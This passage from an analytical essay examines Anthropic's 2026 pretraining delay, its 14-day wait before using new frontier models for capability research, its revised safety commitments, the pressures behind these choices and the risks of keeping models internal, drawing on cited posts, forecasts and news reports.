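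Anthropic separately delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. This delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, though some news reports treated it as part of the release pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and had moved the start of the run from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

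The delay is partly about misuse too, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers. But it protects more against thieves than against customers who misuse the model. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and improved its monitoring.

These steps took staff away from other work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

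Outsiders still can't easily tell how much the training delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to the staff transfers as evidence that Anthropic was serious. The embedded evaluators could answer this question if they saw the company's original schedule and were free to publish their findings.

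### How little the training delay postpones

Even a genuine delay of six weeks may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thought this figure slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

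The estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods while they wait, and the model they start in January can use whatever they find. The delay would set Anthropic back more if pretraining were the main limit on progress.

The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed the wait as a small step towards preventing "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait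 of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for a later milestone. Using the AI Futures Project's model, they estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Since both sets of figures come from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland warns that the waiting-period results are medians of very wide distributions.

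The AI Futures Project praised the waiting period and called the 14-day version "non-negligible", even though it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and so might be inclined to find Anthropic's steps inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

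Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei answers the general complaint by calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both sides can be right, because six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

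The estimates also don't measure the delay's stated purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to protect the weights and improve the next model's alignment. If six weeks of work prevented a theft, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, and Anthropic itself will decide in January whether the work is good enough.

### Revised commitments and early releases

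Developers' safety policies centrally promise that a developer will not release a model it finds too risky until it has put sufficient safeguards in place. A developer whose model nears a threshold can strengthen its safeguards, hold the model back, or change the commitment. Critics were already accusing Anthropic of changing its commitments when it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* alleged that the company had weakened earlier promises while presenting the new safeguards as a precaution. The critics also stressed that such policies are voluntary.

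Anthropic said of the same release that its policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" and apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. It also said it might remove the protections if it later concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold. So Anthropic released the model before finishing the assessment, but with the safeguards that the less favourable result would have required. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty if the safeguards are strong enough, but it would be much less reassuring for a model that might need safeguards nobody has built yet.

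Anthropic made larger revisions in 2026. It dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, for the sake of flexibility, and updated two of its thresholds. Its models were becoming more capable throughout the year, so the company relaxed the commitment at about the time it was becoming more likely to have to stop.

In the November announcements, by contrast, Anthropic slowed down without a rule that forced it to. Competitors, customers and the public cannot rely on a decision that the company may not repeat, though a supporter could see it as proof that a flexible policy works. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, which again leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

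### What else influenced these decisions

The companies had many reasons to act besides their assessments. The evidence that assessments caused changes is strongest where a written rule already tied a rating to an action, as it did for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's framework also required stronger safeguards for Astra once the company could not rule out the Critical rating. Anthropic raised its standard when it decided on the November training delay, so an outsider cannot tell whether the assessment led to the delay or the company's leaders had already decided to slow down.

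Competition usually pushes developers to go faster. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies warned that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But caution can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei reports that almost every time, those companies then became more interested in the practice.

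Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay either. Nolan reports that its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, rose about 7% at the next market opening. Other news may have moved the price that day, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it gives no sign that they thought the delay would be expensive.

Anthropic was also under political pressure. The essay appeared less than a month after elections in which many voters had turned against AI companies, and Democratic leaders had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei presented the voluntary steps as evidence that Anthropic believed in the principles it wanted Congress to adopt. A company may sincerely think a precaution is necessary and also hope it will influence a law. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected a trick because the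 six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats.

Employees also pushed for caution. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

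The article appeared six days before Amodei's essay, but it cannot have caused the training delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in the article. The doubts the article describes may well have contributed. Sources who want their company to slow down have a reason to speak to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that serious disagreement exists than of how many employees share it. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

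Public criticism was growing at the same time. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Amodei explains the change of mind differently. His first reason for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

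Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes does not, and at other times is constrained by circumstances outsiders cannot see. The public record is consistent with this. A developer's assessment probably matters most when it gives people inside the company a specific reason to demand a precaution that other pressures already favour. To test this, an embedded evaluator could look for cases where assessors recommended a burdensome step that no employee, customer or politician was asking for.

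### Models that stay inside the company

A restricted release keeps a model away from most people who might misuse it, at least until a competitor releases a similar one. That may take only a few months, if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely further apart than that. In that time, selected partners can still use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers have anything as good.

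Withholding a model from release does much less to reduce the other dangers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for some of the worst recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An employee could also misuse an internal model, or someone could steal it.

The company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a developer that withholds a model from customers but gives it to its own researchers may reach the next dangerous capability almost as soon as if it had released the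 model. It might even get there sooner if it uses the computers that would have served customers for research.

Only three of the nine decisions restricted what a company's own staff could do with an existing model. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, and Anthropic limited the use of one model and adopted the 14-day wait. The wait covers only research aimed at making later models more capable, so employees can use the new model for other purposes from the first day, subject to the company's other controls.

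Some people inside and outside the companies now want to keep the most capable models internal permanently. According to Mills, companies could still sell products based on these models for business, science and mathematics. This would give outsiders some of the benefits without direct access, and make misuse by customers harder. It would also leave a few companies with tools that nobody else could examine closely, unless governments or embedded evaluators had access too. CyberScoop reports that the evaluators at Anthropic include staff from SecureBio, which works on biological threats. They could examine misuse risks in models the public never sees.
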